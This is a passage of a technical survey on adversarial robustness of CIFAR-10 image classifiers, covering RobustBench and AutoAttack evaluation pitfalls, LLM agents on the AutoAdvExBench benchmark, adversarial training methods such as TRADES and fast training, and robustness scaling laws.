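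A leaderboard with such rules may favor defenses that are easy to test. Croce and colleagues accept this possible bias and say they will lift a restriction once a reliable standard test exists for the excluded type of defense. Until then, they prefer reliable figures for some defenses to doubtful figures for all of them. The restrictions seem to have excluded little of value so far, since they knew of no defense based only on zero gradients with competitive robustness. The case is less clear for randomized defenses, because randomness can also help to prove robustness.

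To join the leaderboard, designers must have a public paper and share their model's weights with the maintainers, who then run AutoAttack. Designers may temporarily withhold the weights if they run AutoAttack themselves, but the maintainers mark the entry as unverified and may remove it later.

RobustBench has two safeguards for cases where AutoAttack is too weak. The first is a warning flag. AutoAttack raises it if Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 points, or 20 images on the CIFAR-10 test set, after the gradient-based attacks have finished. Such a drop suggests gradient masking. Croce and colleagues added the flag after seeing the results for k-winners-take-all, where Square Attack lowered accuracy by more than 10 points.

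The other safeguard is a column for the best known robust accuracy, which is the lowest figure from AutoAttack or any other accepted evaluation. RobustBench ranks models by this column. In the April 2026 copy of the CIFAR-10 leaderboard, 83 of the 99 entries have the same value here as in the AutoAttack column. Eleven others differ by at most 0.13 points, because their designers had added another targeted attack. Only five differ by more. This agreement is encouraging, but an identical value may also mean that nobody has tried a stronger attack on the model.

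### Where the suite is too weak

Four of those five entries have gaps of more than two points:

| Defense | Best known accuracy of the model it modifies | AutoAttack | Best known accuracy | Attack responsible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MeanSparse on the top-ranked network | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% | APGD with BPDA |
| MeanSparse on the fourth-ranked network | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% | APGD with BPDA |
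| Stable neural ODE | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% | AutoAttack plus APGD images from the unmodified model |
| k-winners-take-all | – | 18.50% | 7.40% | 30 restarts of Square Attack and one of APGD |

MeanSparse takes an adversarially trained network and adds an operator that replaces internal values close to their average with the average itself. This removes small variations that an attacker could exploit, but it also removes the gradient for those values, much as rounding does for pixels. If evaluated with AutoAttack alone, MeanSparse would lead the leaderboard by more than 1.5 points. Using BPDA to restore a usable gradient lowers its score to slightly below that of the original network.

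A neural ODE is a network component that computes its output by solving a differential equation. This defense uses equations with stable solutions, so that a small initial disturbance should fade. When tested with AutoAttack, the component appeared to improve accuracy by almost five points. But images made by attacking only the unmodified network lowered the modified network's accuracy to 64.20%, more than two points below the original.

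In these three cases, the addition seems to have made the network harder to attack with AutoAttack without making it more robust. The check that revealed this for the neural ODE takes little compute and suits any defense built on an existing model. It consists of attacking the existing model and testing the new one on the resulting adversarial examples, which the new model should withstand if it is really more robust.

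For k-winners-take-all, repeating Square Attack 30 times instead of once removed more than half of the remaining accuracy, leaving 7.40%. That figure is probably still too high, because Tramèr and colleagues had reduced the accuracy of a different network with the same defense to 0.16%.

In the April 2026 copy, the warning flag appears to be set for the neural ODE and for k-winners-take-all but not for either MeanSparse entry. This reflects a limit of the flag's design, which compares gradient-based attacks with one black-box attack. If both are too weak on a model, the comparison shows no difference. For many older entries, the flag is listed as "Unknown".

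### Overfitting to a known test

A fixed suite also loses value as people design defenses with it in mind, even if no one cheats. Suppose a team tries 20 versions of a new component, none of which changes the network's true robustness. Three of them happen to disturb the gradient, and AutoAttack misses an extra 2% of images on each. If the team keeps the version with the highest score, it will publish one of those three and report a two-point improvement. The more versions the team tries, the more likely it is that one exploits a weakness of the test. The dummy-class defenses may be a more extreme case, since one of them had nearly twice the robust accuracy under AutoAttack as under an attack designed for it.

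Croce and colleagues foresaw this and invited outside researchers to contribute adaptive evaluations to address it. These evaluations take skilled work, though, and few people do it for a defense in the middle of the ranking. Usually, only the team that proposed the defense has any reason to attack it, and that reason is weak.

Attacks can also overfit to the networks they are tested on. Researchers have often tested new attacks on the same two sets of adversarially trained networks, one of them by Mądry and colleagues. When Croce and colleagues wrote their paper, the best two attacks on the Mądry CIFAR-10 network differed by only 0.03 percentage points, or three images. A new attack that beats the others on it by a few images may just suit that network. Researchers can compare attacks more broadly using RobustBench's downloadable models, which numbered more than 80 at the time.

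### Sampling error and what to report

A robust accuracy measured on a sample of images also has a sampling error, which is easy to compute. For an accuracy p measured on n randomly chosen images, the standard error is

standard error = √( p · (1 − p) / n )

and the true value for similar images lies within about two standard errors 95% of the time. The error is largest at an accuracy of 50%:

| Images | Standard error | 95% range |
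| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 5.0 points | ±9.8 points |
| 1,000 | 1.6 points | ±3.1 points |
| 2,500 | 1.0 point | ±2.0 points |
| 10,000 | 0.5 points | ±1.0 point |

With 100 images, an evaluator can't tell whether 52% accuracy is better than 47%. A small sample is most informative when the attack succeeds on all 100 images, because the accuracy under that attack is then almost certainly below 3%.

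Comparisons between two models on the same images are more precise, because images that are easy or hard for both models cancel out. The precision depends on how many images only one of the two models gets right under attack. The fourth and fifth models on RobustBench have robust accuracies of 71.07% and 70.69%, a difference of 38 images. If their results differ on 1,000 images, the standard error of the difference is the square root of 1,000, or about 32 images. A lead of 38 would then be too small to show which model would do better on new images.

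This calculation covers only the choice of images. A weak attack adds an error of its own, always in the defense's favor, and no formula gives its size. Readers can judge it only from the details of the attack, so a useful report of robust accuracy would include at least the following:

| Item | What to state |
| --- | --- |
| Budget | The distance and the exact limit. Several RobustBench entries use 0.031, which is 7.9 color levels and not 8 |
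| Images | How many, how the evaluator chose them, and the 95% range |
| Steps | The number per run, and the accuracy after twice as many, such as 100 and 200 |
| Restarts and targets | The number of each. On CIFAR-10, nine targets cover every wrong class |
| Random draws | How many gradients each step averages, how often the defense classifies each final picture, and whether one error counts as a failure |
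| Attacks | The accuracy under each attack and the worst case per image |
| Original model | For an added component, the same tests on the model without it, and the effect of that model's adversarial examples on the full defense |
| Release | Weights, defense code, attack code, altered pictures and the versions of all software libraries |

Repeating the whole test also helps when a defense is randomized. Croce and Hein did so five times, and the standard deviation of the results ranged from 0.03 to 0.85 points.

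For *AutoAdvExBench*, Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025) collected 211 papers that proposed distinct defenses and came with code. They could reproduce only 46, because most still failed to run after a few hours of manual effort. The most common obstacles were outdated libraries and missing instructions. They stress that this does not mean the other papers are wrong. But nobody can attack a defense they can't run, so the list above includes the library versions.

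### Cutting the test to save compute

Few groups have the computing power to run the full test on the largest networks. Wang (2026) had a single graphics card and shortened the test for *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* by leaving out FAB, running 40 steps instead of 100, and using a fixed set of 2,500 of the 10,000 CIFAR test images.

The defense is another component for networks with adversarial training. An ordinary network multiplies its internal features by a list of weights for each class to get the logits. Wang's version measures the distance between those features and a typical example of each class, which he argues is less sensitive to small changes. Part of each typical example comes from the other pictures in the same batch. He reports improvements of 0.4 to 5.6 points on eleven combinations of network and dataset. On the top RobustBench model, robust accuracy rises from 74.1%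 to 76.4%, which would be a record, but clean accuracy falls from 93.7% to 91.9%.

Wang estimates that the shorter test makes all his figures about half a point too high, and argues that comparisons remain fair because every model is tested the same way. The estimate seems right for the original networks, since his figures for them are at most 0.6 points above those on RobustBench and FAB adds almost nothing on ordinary adversarially trained models. But equal settings don't guarantee equally strong attacks. Wang says the new component obscures the gradient and makes the output jump when the original classifier's answer changes. Attacks on such a model may need more steps than attacks on the original, so stopping at 40 could account for part of the improvement.

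The smaller sample matters most for the smallest improvements. The 0.4-point improvement on CIFAR-100 corresponds to ten images. If the component changed the outcome on 100 images, 55 for the better and 45 for the worse, the net gain of ten would be no larger than the standard error.

Wang did adapt his attacks to the defense. He attacked the original classifier and a smooth version of the new component, then tested the resulting images on the real defense. Closely related attacks broke the neural ODE and MeanSparse. He also ran Square Attack on the full defense. However, he defines the final result as the minimum accuracy across attacks. Taken literally, that is the lowest of several averages, which can be higher than the accuracy when an image counts as correct only if it withstands every attack. The improvements are plausible, but they can't be compared with the leaderboard until the defense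 has been through the full test, with more steps and a per-image count.

When compute is limited, it is better to test fewer images than to weaken the attack, because only the error from a smaller sample has a known size. A full-strength attack on 1,000 images, reported with a margin of error of about three percentage points, is more informative than a weak attack on 10,000.

### Can a program do the adapting?

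AutoAttack automates the part of an evaluation that is the same for every defense. In 2020, Tramèr and colleagues claimed that the rest, adapting the attack to the defense, cannot be automated. Their results leave some room for doubt, because they used well-known techniques to weaken all thirteen defenses they tested, and a computer can try many combinations of such techniques.

Such an automated search would start from a list of losses, step rules and smooth replacements for components that interfere with gradients. Five losses, four step rules and five replacements give 100 combinations. Running each for 100 steps on 100 images takes a million pairs of forward and backward passes, a fifth of what a single 500-step attack on the whole CIFAR-10 test set can take. The search could then run the best few combinations at full strength. It would probably have found the attacks on MeanSparse, since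 its options would include BPDA.

Such a search can only find attacks among the options a person has given it. Imitating the logits of an unmodified picture was key to defeating one detector, and a program would not have tried that unless a person had already thought of it. Someone also has to identify which component needs a substitute and write one that fits. *AUTO-ART* (Talluri, 2026) describes a program that chooses among more than 50 known attacks based on earlier successes, but the evidence for it is thin. One of its signals for gradient masking is a large average gradient, so a defense whose gradient is zero everywhere would not trigger that signal.

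Language models could in principle do more, because they can read a defense's code and write new attacks for it. AutoAdvExBench, the benchmark for which Carlini, Rando and colleagues collected defenses, tests whether they can do this. Its developers include Carlini and Tramèr, who worked together on the 2020 study. The benchmark tests language models as agents, meaning that they can read and write files, run programs and choose their next action from the results.

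For each defense, the agent gets the source code, a working version of the classifier, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images. It can use any method, but it must return 1,000 altered images within the budget. A separate program can check the results, so the score doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of the attack. The agent breaks a defense if it reduces robust accuracy below half of clean accuracy.

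The benchmark has 75 defenses in two groups. The first 51 are real research code from the 46 papers that could be reproduced. The other 24 come from a Google self-study course, whose developers rewrote published defenses to be as simple and easy to analyze as possible. These exercises resemble the puzzles that security professionals train on. Comparing the groups shows whether success on exercises carries over to real code.

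In the version of the paper at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2025, Carlini, Debenedetti and colleagues (2025) report these results:

| Attacker | Exercise-style defenses broken | Real defenses broken |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 75% | 13% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 79% | 30% |
| Strongest ensemble of agents | 87% | 37% |

The two individual models did about equally well on the exercises, but the newer one broke more than twice as many real defenses. A test with only exercises would have missed most of this difference.

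The 37% is based on only 51 defenses, so its sampling error is about 13 points either way. The highest achievable rate is also below 100%, because no correct attack can break a truly robust defense. AutoAttack leaves the CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues with 44.04% accuracy, slightly more than half of its clean accuracy, so even a very good attack on it would count as a failure. The 37% could also be too high, because the language models may have seen published attacks on some of the defenses in training. Carlini and colleagues doubt that this helped much, because giving an agent the published attack paper did not significantly improve its success rate.

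### Where the agents got stuck

The March 2025 preprint tested older models and divided the work into four tasks. The agent first had to get the classifier running on any image, then make it differentiable, then carry out a one-step attack, and finally a multi-step one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on real code at the time, completed these tasks for 31, 22, 13 and 11 of the 51 defenses.

It therefore lost the most defenses, 20, before it had attacked anything. Old software caused much of this loss. None of the models broke any of the 16 defenses written for the first version of TensorFlow, a programming library, because the models kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. Old software is an obstacle for an evaluator, but it has little to do with adversarial examples.

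The later losses matter more for the claim by Tramèr and colleagues. When a component had no useful gradient, the agent had to invent a stand-in, and it often chose a bad one. In one case, a model's stand-in returned the sum of the pixel values. The gradient of that sum isn't zero, so the attack runs, but it gives the attack no useful direction. Carlini and colleagues write that the agents never found the right repair when gradients were obfuscated in this way. Most of the successes in early 2025 thus seem to have come from getting unfamiliar code to run and applying a standard attack, which is valuable but only a small part of adaptation.

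In the conference results, a single model reached 30%, compared with 21% four months earlier. There is no similar breakdown for the newer models, so it is unclear whether they can now repair gradients or are better at handling old code. How much of the 2020 claim still holds depends on which explanation is right, but its strict form, that no adaptation can be automated, already looks doubtful.

All of these figures are for models released by mid-2025, and the benchmark's public attack logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, stop at Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Language models have improved quickly since then, so current agents would probably score well above 37%.

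Evaluators can already use agents without settling the question. In the March tests, a run cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense, far less than an expert's time. If an agent returns images that fool the defense, a short program can confirm that they are within the perturbation budget, and the measured robust accuracy goes down no matter how the agent found them. If the agent fails, the measured accuracy doesn't change, and a person still has to read the code.

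## Training a model to withstand the test

The leading models on RobustBench all get their robustness from adversarial training, which means training a model on adversarial examples generated against it as it learns. The training program takes a batch of images, attacks them using the network's current weights, and adjusts the weights so that the network does better on the attacked images. It then discards the attacked images and attacks the originals again on the next pass through the data, because the network has changed.

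Adversarial examples should be regenerated as the network trains because a fixed set would soon become too easy, although reusing one would take far less computation. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* reports that an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network classified 86.0% of images correctly when the attacker had computed the changes on an ordinarily trained copy, only slightly below its 87.3% with no attack. When the attacker ran the same seven steps of PGD on the network's own weights, accuracy was 50.0%.

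### Minimizing the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average loss on the training images small. Adversarial training replaces the loss on each image with the highest loss that an attacker can cause within the budget:

minimize over weights θ: average over images of ( maximum of loss(f_θ(x′), y) over all x′ with distance(x, x′) ≤ ε )

The maximum inside the brackets is the fixed-budget attack, and the minimum outside is training. If the inner loss were small for every image, no attack within the budget could succeed on any of them. The algorithm alternates between the two:

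1. Take a batch of training images, for example 128 of them.
2. Move each image to a random starting point within the budget.
3. Run a fixed number of PGD steps against the current weights.
4. Compute the loss on the altered images, using the original labels, and its gradient with respect to the weights.
5. Move the weights a small step in the direction that lowers this loss.
6. Discard the altered images and continue with the next batch.

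For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with seven PGD steps of 2 levels each and a budget of 8. They saw no benefit in restarts, since each image gets a new random start on the next pass.

The fifth step treats the altered image as fixed, although changing the weights also changes which image is the worst. Danskin's theorem, a classic result in optimization, explains why this works. Suppose two altered versions of a picture have losses of 2.0 and 1.5. After a tiny change in the weights, the first is still the worst, so the slope of the worst-case loss is the slope of the loss on that picture. The theorem's conditions don't quite hold here, because a neural network's loss has kinks and PGD finds only an approximate worst case. Even so, Mądry and colleagues found that the loss on attacked images fell steadily during training.

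If the attack had found only the second picture, the update would have lowered the loss on that picture and perhaps left the loss on the first as high as before. The strength of the training attack therefore limits what the network can learn.

Network size also limits robustness. A robust network has to correctly classify every image in the box of allowed changes around each original, which takes a more complicated boundary than classifying the originals alone. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some gave the same answer for every image, even though ordinary training made them accurate.

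### TRADES and its weight β

Plain adversarial training uses only attacked images, so the developer has no direct way to say how much clean accuracy matters. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, start by splitting the errors under attack into two groups. The natural error is the share of images that the model gets wrong without any attack. The boundary error is the share that it gets right but that an attacker can push across a decision boundary. The two add up to the total:

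robust error = natural error + boundary error

Their training method, TRADES, has one term for each:

TRADES loss = loss(f(x), y) + β · maximum of KL(f(x), f(x′)) over all x′ within the budget

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two lists of probabilities differ. For each class, it multiplies the original probability by the logarithm of the original probability divided by the new one, and adds up the results. The first term rewards correct answers on unmodified images. The second rewards giving the same answer before and after the attack, whether or not that answer is correct. The weight β sets the balance between them. (Zhang and colleagues write it as 1/λ, but later papers use β.)

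In the earlier example, an attack on a picture of a cat moves the logits from 2.0, 1.0 and −1.0 to 1.4, 1.6 and −1.0. The first term, the loss on the original picture, is 0.35. The second term is β times the divergence, which is about 0.16. Raising β from 1 to 6 increases the total from 0.51 to 1.29, and the second term's share of it from less than a third to nearly three quarters.

The attack inside TRADES looks for the picture with the greatest divergence. It first adds a tiny amount of random noise to the original picture, because without the noise the divergence is at its minimum of zero and its gradient is therefore also zero.

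Zhang and colleagues trained a small CIFAR-10 network with a range of weights and attacked it with 20 steps of PGD at ε = 0.031:

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 91.31% | 26.53% |
| 1 | 87.01% | 44.68% |
| 3 | 83.82% | 49.67% |
| 5 | 81.72% | 50.64% |

Raising β from 0.1 to 1 increased robust accuracy by 18 points and reduced clean accuracy by about four. Raising it from 3 to 5 increased robust accuracy by only one point and reduced clean accuracy by two.

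On a larger network with β = 6, robust accuracy was 56.61% under the same attack. AutoAttack later lowered it to 53.08%, nine points above the network of Mądry and colleagues. The new loss may not explain the whole gap, since Zhang and colleagues also trained with ten attack steps instead of seven and used a slightly smaller budget.

### What one update costs

Researchers usually estimate the compute needed for adversarial training by counting gradients. An ordinary update needs one gradient, and a K-step attack adds K more, so training with a ten-step attack should take eleven times as much compute. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) measured the arithmetic operations in ten-step TRADES training and found nine times as many as in ordinary training.

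At each layer, the backward pass in ordinary training computes the slope of the loss with respect to the layer's input, which it needs to continue backward, and the slope with respect to the layer's weights. Computing each slope takes about as much work as a forward pass. An attack changes only the image, so it can skip the slopes for the weights. An attack step therefore takes about as much work as two forward passes, compared with three for an ordinary training step.

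| Part of the update | Ordinary training | Ten-step TRADES |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack steps, forward and backward | 0 | 20 |
| Output on the original image, for the attack to compare with | 0 | 1 |
| Forward passes for the training loss | 1 | 2 |
| Backward pass for the weights | 2 | 4 |
| Total | 3 | 27 |

The total of 27 is nine times the 3 for ordinary training. The last two rows double because TRADES uses both the original and the altered image. With plain adversarial training, the total would be 23, or 7.7 times the compute of ordinary training. Attack steps that use less compute thus lower the estimate from 11 to 7.7, and the extra work in TRADES raises it to 9. Bartoldson and colleagues note that a better program could save one more pass by reusing the output on the original image.

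Measured running times are roughly consistent with this. Seven-step training should take eight times as long as ordinary training by the gradient count, and 5.7 times as long by the finer count. *Adversarial Training for Free!* (Shafahi, Xu and colleagues, 2019) lists 5,418 minutes for seven-step training on CIFAR-10 and 780 minutes for ordinary training, a ratio of 6.9.

### Getting the attack for free

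Shafahi and colleagues tried to remove this extra computation. A backward pass that computes the gradient for the weights can also produce the gradient for the image with almost no extra work. Their method, free adversarial training, uses the same pass to update the weights and take an attack step.

That gives each image only one attack step per update, so the program trains on the same batch several times in a row, improving the attack each time. With eight repeats, it makes an eighth as many passes through the data, so the total number of updates stays the same. The attack on each new batch starts from the changes left over from the previous batch.

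Training with eight repeats took 785 minutes, practically the same as ordinary training. Against 20 steps of PGD with ten restarts, the network kept 46.33% accuracy, compared with 45.53% for seven-step training. On RobustBench, however, the free method's entry scores 41.47%, while the entry from Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04%. The leaderboard networks may come from different training runs, but the stronger test seems to have turned a lead of almost one point into a deficit of more than two. The method is still used to train robust networks with little computation. *Defense That Attacks* (2025), for example, trained its robust models this way.

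In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) asked why the free method worked when training on plain FGSM pictures did not, even though both take full-size single steps. They suspected that the starting point mattered more than the repeats. Free training starts each attack from the changes left over from the previous one, while FGSM starts from the original image. So they kept the single step, started it from a random point within the budget, and dropped the repeats. Each update needs two backward passes, one for the image and one for the weights. This takes as much computation as five forward passes, compared with three for an ordinary update, or about 1.7 times as much.

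They combined this with general techniques for fast training, such as lower-precision arithmetic and a learning rate that rises and then falls. After 12 minutes of training, the best network reached 46.06% robust accuracy against a 50-step PGD attack with ten restarts. Mądry and colleagues had needed 4,966 minutes of training.

Most of that speedup came from techniques other than the single step. With those techniques, seven-step training took 69 minutes, although on a different network from the original. Going from seven steps to one then cut the time by a further factor of between five and six. In Wong and colleagues' own comparison, the seven-step network kept 50.69% accuracy, more than four points above the best one-step network, although they call their method as effective as PGD training.

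### Catastrophic overfitting

One-step training can also fail completely, which Wong and colleagues call catastrophic overfitting. The network learns to resist the one-step attack but loses its robustness to PGD. This happened in two of these four runs, which differ only in how the training attack starts and how far it moves. The last column follows from arithmetic, assuming no slope is exactly zero.

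| Start | Step, in color levels | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Color values moved by the full 8 levels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original image | 8 | 85.18% | 0.00% | All |
| Random | 8 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 50% |
| Random | 10 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 63% |
| Random | 16 | 86.05% | 0.00% | All |

A step of 16 levels crosses the whole budget, so it ends at the edge wherever it started. In both failed runs, the network therefore trained only on pictures in which every color value had moved by exactly 8 levels. Like the network that Mądry and colleagues trained on FGSM pictures, it could learn to recognize these changes or mask its gradient. With a random start and a moderate step, the training pictures are more varied and this shortcut works less well, although four runs are too few to prove that explanation.

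The failed runs have normal clean accuracy, and they also look robust when tested with the attack used in training. Their robustness to PGD collapses partway through training. When Wong and colleagues stopped the two failing runs early, the networks kept 38.86% and 40.38% accuracy under PGD, though their clean accuracy was only about 71%. A developer can detect the collapse by periodically running a short PGD attack on a few images, and then keep the last weights that withstood it.

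Researchers are still working on the problem. *SORA* (2026), a paper on fast adversarial training, compares other methods with plain FGSM training to see whether they overcome catastrophic overfitting. On RobustBench, the entries labelled as fast adversarial training have robust accuracies between 43% and 45%. Entries near the top of the leaderboard generally train with the full multi-step attack, and the 2024 leader used ten steps per update.

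### From 44% to 74% on CIFAR-10

The table shows five steps in the rise of robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ℓ∞ with ε = 8/255, with figures from RobustBench. The networks are all WideResNets, a standard design. The first number in each network's name is its depth in layers, and the second is a width multiplier. The last column is the boundary error, which is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy.

| Year | Main change | Network | Clean | Robust | Lost to the attack |
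| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | Training on PGD examples | 34-10 | 87.14% | 44.04% | 43.1 points |
| 2019 | Unlabeled pictures | 28-10 | 89.69% | 59.53% | 30.2 points |
| 2020 | Larger network and tuning | 70-16 | 91.10% | 65.87% | 25.2 points |
| 2023 | 50 million synthetic pictures | 70-16 | 93.25% | 70.69% | 22.6 points |
| 2024 | 300 million synthetic pictures | 94-16 | 93.68% | 73.71% | 20.0 points |

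The labels in the second column are simplifications, because each step changed several things. Other entries on the leaderboard help to separate them.

The largest step, more than 15 points, came in 2019 from *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. TRADES had already reached 53.08% that year without extra images, so better training probably accounts for about nine points and the unlabeled images for about six. TRADES suits unlabeled images because only the first term of its loss uses the correct label, and an ordinary classifier can supply a label that is usually right. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) writes out a combined loss in which a standard model labels the extra images and the robust model trains on the original and extra images together.

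The 2020 step came from *Uncovering the Limits of Adversarial Training against Norm-Bounded Adversarial Examples*, which also used extra pictures. Its 28-10 network, the same size as the 2019 network, reached 62.76%, so tuning added about three points. The larger 70-16 network added another three, but it reached only 57.14% when trained without the extra pictures. The pictures therefore added almost nine points, more than the tuning and the larger network together.

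### Synthetic training pictures

Extra photographs of the right kind are hard to find in large numbers, so researchers began to generate images instead. They use a generative model trained on CIFAR-10 to produce millions of new pictures. Some generators can produce a picture of a requested class, and a classifier can label the pictures from those that can't. RobustBench doesn't count these pictures as extra data.

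The quality of synthetic pictures has mattered more than their quantity. A 70-16 network from 2021 that used 100 million of them reached 66.10% robust accuracy. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (2023) used half as many, from a better generator, and reached 70.69% with a network of the same size. Bartoldson and colleagues tested the effect of quality by running one diffusion model with between 5 and 20 steps of noise removal. Fewer steps gave less realistic pictures, and adding more of those pictures to the training set helped less.

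*Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness* (Wu, Song and colleagues, 2025) illustrates what synthetic pictures can add to training, even when their generator was trained on the original pictures. The experiment trained the same network for the same number of updates, changed only the share of synthetic pictures, and measured robust accuracy under 40 steps of PGD.

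| Synthetic share | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 77.16% | 56.85% |
| 20% | 91.28% | 66.73% |
| 50% | 93.28% | 71.29% |
| 90% | 94.40% | 73.77% |
| 100% | 94.41% | 73.56% |

If each pass covered 50,000 pictures, the network with no synthetic data trained on every original 1,000 times. It could memorize the originals and their attacked versions without learning much that carried over to new pictures. With 90% synthetic data, it trained on each generated picture about once. Wu and colleagues conclude that 90% is the best share for their network, but it beat 100% by only 21 test images.

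Bartoldson and colleagues took this furthest in 2024. They generated 100 million pictures with each of three models and trained their network on 500 million samples, with one original for every seven synthetic pictures. Each original therefore appeared about 1,250 times and each synthetic picture once or twice. More data was only part of the improvement. Using the same computation as the 2023 record, they trained a network with less than a third as many weights on more pictures, and it reached 71.59%, almost a point above that record. The remaining two points came from a larger network and more training. Another network, trained without any original pictures, reached 71.7%.

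Training on 500 million samples amounts to 10,000 passes through the original 50,000 pictures. If an ordinary network needs 200 passes, the robust network needs 50 times as many updates of the same size. Each update takes nine times the computation, so training takes 450 times the computation for a network of equal size. Most of the extra computation for a record-setting robust network therefore comes from longer training. The 450-fold increase is within the range Raff and colleagues gave, which was 100 to over 1,000 times.

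### A vision transformer at 74.97%

Wu and colleagues report a vision transformer with a clean accuracy of 95.76% and a robust accuracy of 74.97% under AutoAttack. The April 2026 copy of the leaderboard doesn't list this model, and its top-ranked entry has a lower robust accuracy, 73.71%. A vision transformer is a network that cuts the picture into small patches and learns which patches to combine. Earlier robust transformers had done worse than WideResNets on CIFAR-10. Wu and colleagues attributed this to overfitting to the small dataset and used 50 million synthetic pictures to prevent it.

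They present the result as a gain of 3.9 points over the best WideResNet, but the network they compared it with, which scored 71.07%, had trained for 2,000 passes, while their transformer had trained for 10,000. After 2,000 passes, the same transformer reached 72.17%, so most of the gain came from longer training. The 2024 WideResNet of Bartoldson and colleagues is a fairer comparison because it also trained for the equivalent of 10,000 passes. The transformer leads it by 1.3 points, all because of higher clean accuracy. The attack lowers the transformer's accuracy by 20.8 points and the WideResNet's by 20.0.

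The paper gives the training speed, 3.18 updates per second, but not the total time. With batches of 1,024 pictures, a pass through 50,000 pictures takes about 49 updates, so 10,000 passes take about 488,000 updates, or roughly 43 hours. The hardware was a TPU v4-256, a group of Google's AI processors. If 256 is the number of cores, at two per chip, the run took about 5,500 chip-hours.

The main assumption is that a pass means 50,000 pictures, the usual convention for CIFAR-10 even when the pictures are synthetic. If it meant all 50 million, the run would have taken almost five years. The estimate also assumes a constant speed and leaves out interruptions, tests and the shorter runs that Wu and colleagues used to choose their settings.

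At least one figure from 2026 is higher than the transformer's 74.97%. Wang measured 76.4% with his shortened version of AutoAttack. Until someone runs the full test on his model, the 74.97% is better supported, although it too comes only from the transformer's developers.

### The price in clean accuracy

Adversarial training raised the error rate of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network on unmodified pictures, the only kind that matters to most users, from 4.8% to 12.7%.

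Zhang and colleagues give a simple example in which any gain in robustness requires a loss of clean accuracy. Suppose that each input is a single number between 0 and 1, and that the correct class alternates between two values in strips of width ε. A classifier that follows the strips is always correct when there is no attack. But every input is within ε of a neighboring strip, so an attacker can always change the answer, and robust accuracy is zero. A classifier that always gives the same answer has 50% accuracy with or without an attack.

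This proves that accuracy and robustness can conflict, but it is weak evidence about CIFAR-10. In the example, the attack changes the input so that the correct answer is different. A change of 8 levels rarely turns a picture of a cat into one of a dog, so in principle a classifier could be both accurate and robust on nearly all the pictures.

Wang attributes the conflict between accuracy and robustness to the network itself. He argues that an ordinary final layer reacts strongly to small differences in the features it receives, which helps it tell similar classes apart but also lets an attacker change the scores easily. Making the layer less sensitive should then reduce accuracy somewhat, which fits the lower clean accuracy of his modified networks.

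A shortage of training data seems to explain much of the accuracy lost on CIFAR-10. In the experiment with synthetic pictures, raising their share from zero to 90% increased both clean and robust accuracy by about 17 points. The effect is probably smaller for WideResNets, which depend less on large amounts of data, but in 2020 extra pictures still raised the 70-16 network's clean accuracy from 85.29% to 91.10%. That increase was about two thirds as large as the gain in robust accuracy. Since robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, making fewer ordinary mistakes also leaves more room for robustness.

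With enough data, the choice of β also matters less. Wu and colleagues trained a smaller transformer on the 50 million synthetic pictures with β from 2 to 6. Clean accuracy fell with each increase in β, from 95.21% to 93.07%. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack was highest at β = 3 (71.31%) and lowest at β = 6 (70.69%).

In the 2019 experiment, each increase in β raised robust accuracy. Here, raising β from 2 to 6 lowered clean accuracy by two points and didn't improve robust accuracy.

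Robust models still lose some clean accuracy. According to Bartoldson and colleagues, the best clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 is about 100%, so the most accurate robust model gives up around four points. The transformer's 95.76% is higher than the 94.78% of the undefended network on RobustBench, but that network is small and had ordinary training without synthetic pictures.

Some developers recover part of the lost clean accuracy by combining an accurate network with a robust one. Two such entries on RobustBench have clean accuracies of 95.19% and 95.23%, about two points above the robust 70-16 networks from 2023. Their robust accuracies are 69.71% and 68.06%, between one and three points below those networks.

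## How far more compute can go

Bigger networks, more training images and longer training account for much of the rise in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. To find out how far this approach could go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of different sizes on different amounts of data and fitted scaling laws to the results. These formulas predict a network's loss from its size and the amount of training data. The study took 238 training runs and more than 10^22 arithmetic operations.

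### The runs and the formula

The networks were eight WideResNets with between 6 million and 316 million weights. The training pictures came from three generators. One of them ran with five different numbers of noise-removal steps, so there were seven collections of different quality in total. Bartoldson and colleagues measured quality by the Fréchet inception distance (FID), which compares the statistics of synthetic pictures with those of real ones. A lower FID is better, and 0 means the statistics match. The best collection had an FID of 1.65 and the worst had 35.54. Each training run used between 5 million and 100 million pictures, nearly all of them only once.

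After training, they attacked the CIFAR-10 test images with 40 steps of PGD on the margin loss, which leaves accuracy about one point higher than AutoAttack does. They then computed the TRADES loss. This formula fitted the results well:

loss = 6.69 / N^0.24 + B / D^0.23 + E

B = 9.89 · (1 + FID)^−0.28

E = 0.48 · (1 + FID)^0.16

N is the number of weights and D is the number of training pictures. Doubling either one reduces its term by about 15%. E is the loss that remains no matter how large N and D get. Worse pictures raise E and lower B, so the final loss is higher and adding more of the same pictures helps less.

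The record network from 2024 had 366 million weights and trained on 500 million pictures with an FID of about 1.65. For these values the three terms are 0.06, 0.08 and 0.56, and the loss is about 0.70. Bartoldson and colleagues convert loss to accuracy with a straight line fitted to their runs:

accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · loss

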